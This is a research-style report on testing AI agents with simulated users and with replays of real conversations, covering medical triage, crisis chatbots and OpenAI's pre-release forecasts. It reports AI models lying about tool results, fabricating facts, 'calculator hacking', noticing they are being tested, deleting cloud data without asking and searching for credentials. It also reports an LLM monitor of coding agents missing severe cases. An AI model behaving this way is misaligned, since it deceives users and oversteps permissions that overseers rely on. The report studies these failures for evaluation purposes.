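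The choice of training data also matters, and real data from one setting may not help much in another. Wu and Khatua, in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, describe spending a month on synthetic data before deciding to collect real users' responses for their model, HumanLM. But the version trained on opinions had the lowest index of the four on τ-bench.

To help test rare failures, a trained simulator also has to react realistically to mistakes that its training data may not contain. Google Research's *ConvApparel* tests this ability. People talked to either a good shopping assistant or a deliberately bad one. The researchers trained a simulator only on conversations with the good assistant, then checked whether it showed frustration with the bad one, as people had. A developer could test a serious failure the same way, by leaving it out of the training data and comparing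 the simulator's reaction with people's.

### Simulated users who change with the agent

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) show in *The Illusion of Intervention* that when developers test two versions of an agent with the same personas, differences in the results can come from something other than the agents. Developers usually compare versions this way, and they assume that the agents account for any difference.

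A persona leaves most of a person's life unspecified, and the language model simulating the customer fills in the rest from the whole conversation, including what the agent writes. For example, if the persona is a 30-year-old man talking to a health coach, the model may continue as a serious athlete when the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, but as someone who rarely exercises when the coach uses simpler language. Two coaches tested with the same persona can therefore end up talking to different simulated customers.

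To detect this drift, Lin and colleagues ask simulated users about things that an agent can't change, such as their race or citizenship. In one experiment, simulated users discussed a book or a film with an agent that was either positive or negative about it. If real people were randomly assigned to the two agents, both groups should give similar answers about themselves. With most of the simulators, the answers differed substantially between the groups. The two exceptions for films were among the smallest and oldest models. Lin and colleagues suggest that these models were worse at inferring what kind of person would fit the conversation.

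Adding details to the persona often reduced the drift. In a related survey experiment, however, adding region, income, education and marital status at first made the drift worse for several models. Details connected to the topic of the conversation usually reduced it, although one model barely improved.

Persona drift could make a new customer-service agent look safer than it is. If the new version asks more precise questions, the simulated customers may become more organized and make fewer mistakes, while real customers would stay as confused as before. Drift also makes choosing personas in proportion to real users less effective, because the agent's messages can change the mix during the test.

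### Checking the scores given to simulators

A high realism score is useful only if a bad simulator would have received a lower one. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested this by creating bad simulators. They took sessions in which real users worked with agents on projects such as web apps and games, and had GPT-5.6 Terra play each user with a new agent. They then introduced ten faults, one at a time. For example, they told the simulated user to approve broken work, gave it a different goal, made it stop early or told it to favor a particular agent.

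Adapted versions of three existing methods for scoring simulators, including SimulatorArena's, each detected only five or six of the ten faults. None detected favoritism toward one agent, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks. The combined scores were higher for simulated users who approved broken work than for normal ones. This fault is especially harmful in a test for rare failures, because a user who accepts everything may end the conversation before a serious mistake becomes visible.

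Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose a new set of measures that detects all ten faults. They developed it after seeing what the older methods missed, so it may be less good at detecting faults that nobody has thought to introduce. They also used it to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions. The simulator from SimulatorArena came closest to the reference ranking of agents, while one based on user profiles behaved most like the real users.

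Developers can run the same kind of check on their own simulators by telling the simulated customer to overlook a particular serious mistake and seeing whether the realism score falls. If it doesn't, a high score for the original simulator is no evidence that its customers would react to that mistake as people do.

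## Do simulated patients and people in crisis predict real outcomes?

A customer-service test can end with a check of the database, but even correct medical advice helps only if the patient understands it and acts on it. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested that step in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They then repeated the experiment with simulated patients and compared the results.

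### Ten medical cases and 1,298 people

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about medical problems that people might face at home. They revised each one until they agreed on the best course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions relevant to each case.

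Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned each to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website. Participants imagined they were the patient in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

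| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | 48% or less | about 43% |

(The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models, which gives the 48%.)

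People who used the models were less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition, and no better at choosing what to do. A developer who had tested only the models would have expected them to help a lot.

### Where the conversations broke down

Some of the loss occurred because the models didn't have all the relevant information. They mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with 91% to 99% when they were given the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

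The rest of the loss came after the model had made a useful suggestion. In about half or more of the conversations that mentioned a relevant condition, the participant didn't include one in the final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, so participants did little better than they would have by picking from the suggestions at random.

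Small differences in what people wrote could also change the advice. Two participants with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which a doctor would probably have asked about.

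### Simulated patients with the same cases

GPT-4o played every patient in the simulation. It was told that it had no medical knowledge and that it should use everyday language, keep its messages reasonably short and invent no symptoms. In each conversation, it consulted one of the three models and then answered the same two questions as the human participants. Running each scenario ten times with each model produced 300 conversations.

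The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right course of action in 57.3%. These rates were higher than those for real people by at least 26 percentage points for conditions and about 14 points for the course of action.

The simulation was also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find hard, so subtracting those differences wouldn't fix it. With GPT-4o as the adviser, if simulated patients chose the right course of action ten percentage points more often in one scenario than in another, people did so only about 3.3 points more often. The figures for Llama 3 and Command R+ were 3.1 and 2.0 points. For naming conditions, Bean and colleagues found no relationship between simulated and human results, but with only ten scenarios in each comparison, they can't rule out a modest one.

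The simulated patients also varied far less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, the simulated patient chose the right course of action in all ten runs or in none. That implies a correlation between runs, ρ, of about 0.85 or more, so the 300 conversations provide about as much information as 35 independent ones. The study calculated its margin of error of 5.6 points as if all 300 were independent, but for new scenarios of the same kind, the margin should be about three times as wide.

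One likely reason for the optimism is that the model playing the patient was given the whole scenario and could name a relevant condition 94.7% of the time without help. Telling the model to have no medical knowledge doesn't remove that knowledge, which may still affect the symptoms it mentions. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found a similar problem outside medicine. Real users revealed 56% of what they wanted in their first message, while ordinary models told to play the user revealed much more and then repeated themselves.

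Bean and colleagues tested only one simulator with one set of instructions, and they added this part of the study after registering their plan. A different simulator might have done better. But they had adapted their instructions from what they considered the best existing method for simulating patients, so a developer could easily have relied on something similar.

### Do the results hold for newer models?

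The participants were paid £2.25 each to act as patients, and none of them was in pain or afraid of dying. Real patients can answer questions about their own bodies that a written case doesn't cover, but they may be too frightened to describe their symptoms clearly. The study can't show which effect is larger.

The models are also old, since the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people using them would do better.

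Newer models still make serious triage errors, at least in tests with written cases. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, under-triaged more than half of emergencies, recommending an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of a trip to the emergency department. When relatives or friends in a borderline case played down the symptoms, the odds of a different recommendation were 11.7 times as high, and most changes were toward less urgent care. The size of this effect is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 3.7 to 36.6. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such failures are partly due to how testers present a case.

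In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed six models conversations between a nurse and a patient, revealing more of each conversation in stages and asking at five points how urgent the case was. The models picked out relevant details from the later messages, yet they gave the correct answer a lower probability as the conversation went on. Better-informed patients wouldn't fix this weakness. Language models wrote 425 of the conversations and clinicians wrote the other 50.

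Newer models can also be less consistent than Bean and colleagues' simulation suggests. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports that when researchers entered each case several times unchanged, GPT-5 gave both correct and incorrect recommendations in 42% of cases.

None of these newer tests had members of the public consult the model, so they neither confirm nor refute the gap between people and simulated patients. A registered trial listed by Syfrah is closer to a replication because it randomly assigns laypeople to use either DeepSeek or a search engine.

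### Simulated people at risk of suicide

In mental-health tests, clinicians have checked the graders more thoroughly than the simulated users. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes a first attempt in which the grader matched 15 clinicians' ratings only 41% to 60% of the time, depending on the aspect of safety. After a redesign, agreement rose to the levels given earlier. But an accurate grader shows only how the agent treated the simulated user, and the agent might treat a real one differently.

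Bentley and colleagues asked clinicians to rate the simulated users in their 90 conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. The users averaged 3.43 for how realistically they presented as people with mental-health concerns and 2.89 for how realistically they communicated. Judging by the clinicians' comments, repetition was the least realistic feature.

The simulated users also often failed to follow their profiles. Clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the intended level 71.6% of the time, and most mismatched ratings were too low. Their ratings of disclosure, or how openly the user talks about suicidal thoughts, matched only 36.5% of the time. If the three levels were equally common in the profiles, random ratings would have matched a third of the time.

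Users who disclose little, like the man who asks for help with a cover letter, are the hardest for an agent to recognize. A developer can't assume that the tests include such users just because the profiles call for them. But clinicians rated disclosure as low in 27.4% of cases, so the developer could sort the conversations by what the simulated users wrote. In a test with 200 conversations, about 55 would then count as low disclosure. If none of the 55 contained a failure, the agent could still be failing up to 5.3% of such users.

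Bentley and colleagues studied an early version of VERA-MH with ten user profiles. Belli and colleagues have since expanded the set to 100, made the simulated users less polite and less long-winded, and told them to leave if the chatbot seemed to have nothing more to offer. Many now end the conversation in apparent frustration. That sounds more realistic, but VERA-MH still uses only synthetic conversations, and Bentley and colleagues say they don't yet know whether its results carry over to real ones.

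*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated users aged 13 to 17 in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. Its 106 scenarios, written by clinicians, cover risks including suicide, psychosis, eating disorders, abuse and unhealthy reliance on the chatbot. Four clinicians compared two models for the role of the teenager. The researchers chose GPT-5.6 Terra because the clinicians rated it "very realistic" in seven of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other five. No teenagers checked whether the messages sounded like theirs.

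The chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable safety criteria without special instructions, and 24.9% with a prompt that gave the user's age range and asked for extra care. Each scenario had about nine versions, and failing a criterion in any one of them counted as failing it, so these percentages are not failure rates per conversation. A chatbot with a 5% chance of failing in each of nine independent versions would have a 37% chance of failing in at least one.

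Comparing the two prompts is more informative. The safety prompt reduced failures involving emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. A developer can learn from this which problem the prompt leaves unsolved, even if the rates differ for real teenagers.

### What happens in longer conversations?

Longer conversations often reveal failures that single messages miss, as in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, reported a similar pattern in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (November 2025). Working with psychiatrists at Stanford, it tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with thousands of messages from teen test accounts. It found that performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations (quoted in Harrison Dupré, *Fundamentally Unsafe*), but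 also noted improvements in how the chatbots handled explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm.

Meta told Education Week (2025) that the tests came before important safety updates, and another company said the assessment didn't reflect safeguards such as break reminders and notifications to parents.

Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) covers more than 3,100 exchanges with five apps built for therapy, across 13 conditions including suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania. The group rated one app, Wysa, an "unacceptable" risk, partly because it failed to recognize signs of psychiatric emergencies. If the testers spread the exchanges evenly, each app had about 48 per condition, enough to expose an app that regularly misses emergencies. But even 48 independent tests without a failure wouldn't rule out a failure rate of 6%, and exchanges within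 one conversation aren't independent.

Two school apps did much better. After a simulated crisis, each had a trained person on the phone with the test account's guardian within 15 minutes. VERA-MH scores would not reflect this, because they cover only the chatbot's text and exclude pop-ups and calls from staff.

A long conversation gives an agent more chances to fail, so a higher failure rate in long conversations doesn't prove that the agent gets worse over time. If an agent failed independently on a constant 1% of messages, it would fail at least once in about 5% of five-message conversations and 33% of forty-message ones. To find out whether the agent gets worse, the developer has to compare its failure rate per message early and late in the same conversations.

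Mock and colleagues also isolated the effect of how the user responds to a refusal. When a chatbot refused a request, they copied the conversation and continued one copy with a teenager who accepted the refusal and the other with one who pushed back. Without the safety prompt, pushing back raised the failure rate by 11.9 percentage points for help with substance misuse and by 11.8 points for diagnosing mental-health conditions. With the prompt, the increases were 4.0 and 9.9 points.

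The failure rate in such a test therefore depends on how often the simulated teenagers push back. If half of real teenagers pushed back and none of the simulated ones did, the test without the safety prompt would underestimate failures on substance misuse by about six percentage points. Mock and colleagues' conversations also end after 20 exchanges, so they can't show what happens when a teenager returns to the same chatbot every night for months.

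### Testing without putting people at risk

Bean and colleagues used written cases partly to limit the risk to participants. A similar trial for suicide risk would have to recruit people in crisis and give them an agent that might fail them. Even at the tolerated failure rate of 0.1%, the agent would be expected to mishandle three crises in a trial of 3,000 people. An ethics committee would be very unlikely to approve such a trial.

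Developers therefore have strong reason to test with simulated users first. An agent can give a simulated user dangerous instructions without hurting anybody, and the developer can look for the cause before release. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation this way, as a stage before clinical use.

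If researchers can't run a trial with real people in crisis, they have no results to check the simulator against. Bean and colleagues had 1,298 people to compare their simulated patients with, so they could discover that the simulation was too optimistic. A similar error in simulating suicidal users could go unnoticed until after release.

De-identified records of real conversations supply some of the cases that simulations miss, including ones few people would think to write. In the audit of Ash by Stamatis and colleagues, one user had devised a code of shapes and colors for thoughts of self-harm, in which red meant "about to do it". The app's safety classifier missed later messages in this code, although the chatbot interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources. Developers who have seen this case can write similar test scenarios.

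But records are a slow way to measure rare failures. If about 1% of conversations with Ash involve suicidal thoughts or self-harm, clinicians would have to read about 300,000 conversations to find 3,000 such cases. The audit also included only users who had agreed to share their data for research, and people who refuse may behave differently.

A record also rarely shows what happened to the user afterward. In one of the three conversations that Stamatis and colleagues counted as failures, Ash gave no crisis resources, but the user later wrote that their urge to self-harm had gone away after they talked to it. Without that comment, a reader couldn't have known whether the user felt better or had given up on the conversation.

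Records of conversations between people are easier to obtain but less relevant. *PSI-Bench* (2026) compares simulated depression patients with 1,398 human conversations. Of these, 923 are chats in which one crowdworker seeks help and another offers support, and the rest are transcripts of counseling or motivational interviews. These conversations can show whether a simulated patient sounds like someone talking to a supporter or counselor, but people may write differently to a chatbot.

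Clinicians can play the patients. They can react to an agent's mistakes as they happen and deliberately disclose very little, which VERA-MH's simulated users did not do reliably. But clinicians know which details matter and what a good reply looks like, so they may give the agent more useful information than a patient would. Their experience also comes from people who reached care. Mock and colleagues note that teenagers often fear that a clinician will tell their parents, so a clinician may never have heard what a teenager would type to a chatbot. The time required is another limit, since 3,000 conversations of 20 minutes each would take 1,000 hours.

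People who have been suicidal in the past can point out hints that clinicians would miss, replies that would have made them close the app, and situations that the test leaves out. VERA-MH's developers invited comments from people with such experience during a 60-day consultation. Developers could also ask them to tell real messages from simulated ones, with their consent and support available, since the messages may be distressing. Their judgments can improve the scenarios but can't establish how often an agent will fail. Only people who survived and are willing to talk about it can volunteer, and they may not remember exactly how they wrote or thought during the crisis.

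A developer can also run an experiment like Bean and colleagues' on safer problems, such as poor sleep or stress at work, and check whether the simulator predicts how people behave. If it doesn't, the developer has little reason to trust it for crises. Even if it does, the developer has to assume that it would work as well for someone who is suicidal.

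## Does replaying real conversations work better than inventing them?

A developer whose agent already has users can test a new version on conversations that real people in crisis had with an earlier one, instead of inventing them. OpenAI's deployment simulation does this by cutting off a real conversation after one of the user's messages and having an unreleased model write the next reply. If the man with the cover letter were a real user, the new model would have to respond to his hint as he wrote it.

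In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's researchers tested the method on GPT-5-series Thinking models, which reason before they answer. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 categories of misbehavior.

### From a real conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
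2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for every kind, and count how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates with the forecast.

If developers freeze the graders before release, they can't adjust them later to make a forecast look right. Comparing the forecast with the agent's behavior after release then shows how far off the forecast was. Developers can rarely measure this error for tests with simulated users.

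Eleven of the 20 categories cover disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the others cover deception, such as inventing a tool's results. A GPT-5 model graded only the last reply in each conversation. The rates are per 100,000 replies in all the sampled traffic, so they estimate the overall failure rate, π × q, not q.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

The best evidence comes from the forecasts for GPT-5.4, because the researchers made them without having seen the outcomes. The table gives some of the results per 100,000 replies. In calculator hacking, the model uses the browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search.

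| Misbehavior | Replay forecast | Previous model's rate | GPT-5.4's rate after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

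The forecast for lying about tools was very good, but the one for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for this model. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error across the releases was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically get a forecast of about 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

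Forecasts and outcomes were also strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others, so a forecast that repeated the previous model's rates could have a high correlation too.

The researchers therefore compared replay with two simpler methods. One assumes that each rate will be the same as for the previous model. The other uses the hard prompts from OpenAI's system cards, which are real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. Neither uses simulated users, so the study doesn't show directly whether replay forecasts better than invented conversations.

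When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the hard prompts. Three of the hard prompts' six misses involved extremism, where every model had a perfect score and the prompts therefore predicted no change. Without that category, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10.

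A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by that much. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, replay was right eight times and the hard prompts nine times. Over all 27 cases, replay was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times.

To compare the forecast rates themselves, the researchers gave each forecast a score:

score = −(K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)) / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of replies graded after release, and K is the number of those replies that contained the misbehavior. A lower score is better because it means the observed count was less surprising given the forecast.

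By this measure, replay's predictions were closer than the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories, but replay's average score was no better (p = 0.66). Many rates barely changed between models, which made the previous model's rate a good prediction. Replay was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine.

This test provides little evidence about crises, because the average mostly reflects common misbehavior. The difference between the two methods' scores was about 700 times as large for fabricated facts as for self-harm. The previous model's rate was the better forecast in all three mental-health categories in the table, although the differences for self-harm and delusions were small.

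Replay did better than the hard prompts, with a lower score in six of nine categories and a better average (p = 0.047). The researchers don't consider this result confirmed, because they found and corrected an error in the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes. Before the correction, replay had done better in eight categories (p = 0.006).

The forecasts in these tests were also made after GPT-5.4's release. The researchers had registered an earlier set before the release, then improved the replay system and registered new forecasts before looking at the outcomes. The earlier set did not significantly beat either the previous rates (p = 0.64) or the hard prompts (p = 0.13).

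Even an accurate forecast may not give the true failure rate, because the same grader measures both the forecast and the outcome. GPT-5.4's rate of unsafe help with self-harm was 3.7 per 100,000 replies. A grader that wrongly flags 3 in every 100,000 harmless replies would account for most of that rate, and it would wrongly flag about as many in the replays. The forecast and the outcome would then agree closely even though most of the flagged replies were harmless.

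### Where did the largest errors come from?

A forecast can be wrong because the replay system differs from the real product, or because users write different things to the new model. The researchers separated these causes with three rates for GPT-5.4:

- A is its rate when it replays conversations that users had with GPT-5.2, which is the forecast;
- B is its rate when it replays conversations that users had with GPT-5.4 itself;
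- C is its rate in real use.

The total error is then the product of two ratios:

C / A = (C / B) × (B / A)

C and B involve the same model and the same users' messages, so C / B measures the error from the replay system. B and A involve the same model and replay system, so B / A measures the effect of changes in what users wrote. If A is 8, B is 10 and C is 30 per 100,000, the replay system accounts for a factor of 3 and the change in users' messages for a factor of 1.25, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 3.75. If A were 20 instead, the two errors would partly cancel, and the forecast would be too low by a factor of only 1.5.

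For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the replay system, including most of the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. With a perfect replay system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the kind ChatGPT uses, and they have since fixed this.

That is encouraging, because engineers can improve a replay system but can't control what users write. However, GPT-5.4 came out only about three months after GPT-5.2, and users' messages might change much more after a release that added major new features.

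Rates can also change while the model stays the same. For the typical category, the researchers found that rates varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next. Some of the weekly variation may have come from updates to ChatGPT's system prompt. The researchers now think replaying only the most recent conversations may be better.

OpenAI compared two replays of the same conversations, one with GPT-5.6 Sol and one with GPT-5.5. The comparison removes any error that affects both models equally. If the replay system missed two thirds of each model's failures, both measured rates would be a third of their true values, but their ratio would be correct. OpenAI predicted from this comparison that Sol would give about 40% fewer disallowed mental-health responses, with the rate falling from 0.03% to 0.02% of replies.

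OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations and compared the results with the model's real rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deception and similar misbehavior. These figures cover only the error from the replay system, so the forecasts for Sol could have had larger errors.

OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the replay system too much. Its published forecasts suggest that such changes can have a large effect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast that about 56 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.5 would violate the harassment policy. Less than three months later, the forecast for Sol was 8.6 per 100,000, yet OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment between the two models. So most of the drop must have come from changes in the measurement or the traffic.

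### How rare a failure can replay reveal?

After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehavior and calculated the search's detection limit. They assumed that the search finds any kind of misbehavior that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and that there are at most ten new kinds. To keep the total risk of missing one at 5%, they allowed a 0.5% risk for each.

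If a kind of misbehavior occurs 20 times on average in samples of this size, it has about a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The limit is therefore

20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.003%

or one reply in 35,000. The search found nothing new, so under these assumptions any new kind of misbehavior in GPT-5.4 was rarer than that. The same calculation applies to replays before release.

| Replies searched | Rarest new misbehavior the search would reliably find |
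|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 700,000 | 1 in 35,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 200 million | 1 in 10 million |

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. But a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce ten such failures daily, on average.

The assumption about the search is hard to verify. The researchers report that searching replays would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. But this is one fairly common behavior, and they checked after they knew about it.

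A test of a related system gives some reason to doubt that a search would reliably recognize new problems. OpenAI uses a language model to monitor its coding agents and rate the severity of any misbehavior. To test the monitor on unfamiliar problems, OpenAI removed the description of one category at a time from its instructions. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the severe cases as severe, although it rated 95% of them either severe or one level lower. Staff mainly read the cases rated severe, so they could have overlooked many of the others. If a search recognizes only half of the occurrences of a new problem, its detection limit doubles.

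Randomly sampling conversations is a slow way to get a useful bound on the rate of known failures in crises. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts. An agent that mishandles 0.1% of those messages would fail about once in 2 million messages overall. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000.

A random sample of 700,000 messages would contain about 350 with signs of suicidal thoughts. Even if the new model handled all 350 well, it could still fail on up to 0.9% of such messages. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the developer would have to replay about 6 million messages.

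Selecting the crisis conversations first and replaying only those would require far fewer replays. The assistant in the running example meets 15,000 users in crisis a week, so a good detector could collect 3,000 real openings in two days. If the new model made no mistakes on them, its failure rate on the next reply would be below 0.1% in the kinds of crises the detector finds. Claude Opus 4.5's 91% score on real conversations begun by older models came from a similar test. OpenAI's researchers also suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it, but leave this to future work.

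### Do models recognize a replay as a test?

Replayed conversations contain few of the signs that reveal an artificial test. To measure this, the researchers had separate copies of GPT-5.2 classify finished conversations as tests or real use. They also checked GPT-5.2's written reasoning for mentions of being tested, graders, or oversight.

| Measure | Real use | Replays | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
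| Conversation classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of the model's alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 27% in alignment tests |
| Reasoning considers graders or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8% to 76% |

The difference is large, but the conventional tests were easy to recognize. They included math exams, coding problems and situations that encourage cheating. The classifier mostly relied on clues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". None of the tests was a simulated conversation with someone in crisis, which might be much harder to tell from a real one.

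The figures for replays are also averages over ordinary traffic. If GPT-5.2 often suspected a test when a user mentioned suicide, the average would hardly change, because such messages are rare. A developer who wants to certify behavior in crises would have to measure test awareness in those conversations separately.

Newer models may recognize replays more often. OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and found signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected a test in 9.6% of cases. The rate was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original sessions. Those sessions came from a mixture of models, so Astra's own rate in real use might be higher than 0.76%.

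### Replaying agents that use tools

An agent that uses tools is harder to replay because its next action depends on files, websites and databases that may have changed. The developer also can't let an unreleased model act on the live systems, since it might delete data or leak secrets.

OpenAI's researchers had another language model write the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which employees had used a coding agent, and gave the model that simulated the tools four kinds of help:

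- the original session, including what the tools had returned;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a database of tool responses from other sessions;
- read-only access to network services.

A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It mistakenly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra help and 49.5% when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misbehavior were also close to those in real use.

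Later results were slightly worse. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated version won 42% of the time when OpenAI tested Sol and 42.6% when it tested Astra. The judge had changed, so the simulation may not have become less realistic.

The original session helps most when the new model does roughly what the old one did. When the new model does something different, the simulator has less to copy and must invent more of the response. Its responses are therefore likely to be least reliable when the new model does something the old one never tried, which is also when a developer most needs to know what would happen.

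Replays have nevertheless helped OpenAI anticipate problems with its coding agents. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used them to predict that the model would take severe unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then monitored employees' real use and found increases of similar size.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks for Astra and flagged severe actions in 34 of them, compared with 73 for Sol, a difference too large to be chance. Astra was more likely than Sol to be flagged for searching for credentials, though. If the tasks were independent, the upper bound on Astra's rate of flagged actions in such replays is about 0.08%. OpenAI cautions that the results are more informative about use inside the company than about outside users.

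### What do old conversations leave out?

Replay tests only one reply, so it doesn't show how the user would react to it. The earlier replies also come from the old model. Suppose the old model noticed the hint in the cover-letter conversation and asked the man how he was feeling, and he disclosed his suicidal thoughts. If the developer replays the conversation from that point, the new model only has to respond to an explicit disclosure. In real use, the new model might never have asked, so the man might never have told it.

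Replaying the conversation from the hint could reveal the mistake, but only if the grader counts not asking as a mistake. The test still wouldn't show whether the man would drop another hint or leave. In early experiments, the researchers found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. But those estimates were of average rates across all kinds of conversation, and failures in a crisis may depend more on what happens over several messages.

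Simulated users can react to the new model, which is one reason OpenAI also runs tests with them. On self-harm, the two methods gave similar results for GPT-5.6 Sol. With simulated users, it scored only slightly below GPT-5.5, and the replays showed no significant change.

Old conversations also can't show how people will use a feature that doesn't exist yet. If a new version can remember past conversations or call a doctor, users may ask for things that nobody asked of the old one. Replaying old conversations with a new model can still reveal new problems, as it would have with GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, but only if those conversations include situations where the problems can occur.

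OpenAI's sample also leaves out much of the traffic. The ChatGPT study covers only users who let the company use their data to improve its models. It excludes conversations with attached files, ChatGPT Enterprise, products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, and Temporary Chats, which don't appear in a user's history. People may well prefer a Temporary Chat for a subject like suicide, and the replays can't show how the agent handles those conversations.

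Removing personal information can also distort the results. OpenAI suspected that this step made its grader wrongly flag facts as fabricated, and that it may have affected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differently.

### Can outsiders replay conversations?

Normally, only the company that runs an agent has its users' conversations, so outside testers need a substitute. The researchers tried WildChat, the public collection that Zhu and colleagues used for their user profiles. People agreed to share these conversations in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers had three newer models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of the conversations.

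Forecasts based on WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They are accurate enough to give outsiders a rough idea of which problems are common, but they would often miss small differences between models.

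Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either, which makes deception harder to detect. When the graders couldn't see the reasoning, the average error for deception and similar misbehavior rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although that difference could be due to chance. WildChat may also work better for OpenAI's models than for other companies', because the conversations came from people using OpenAI's models.

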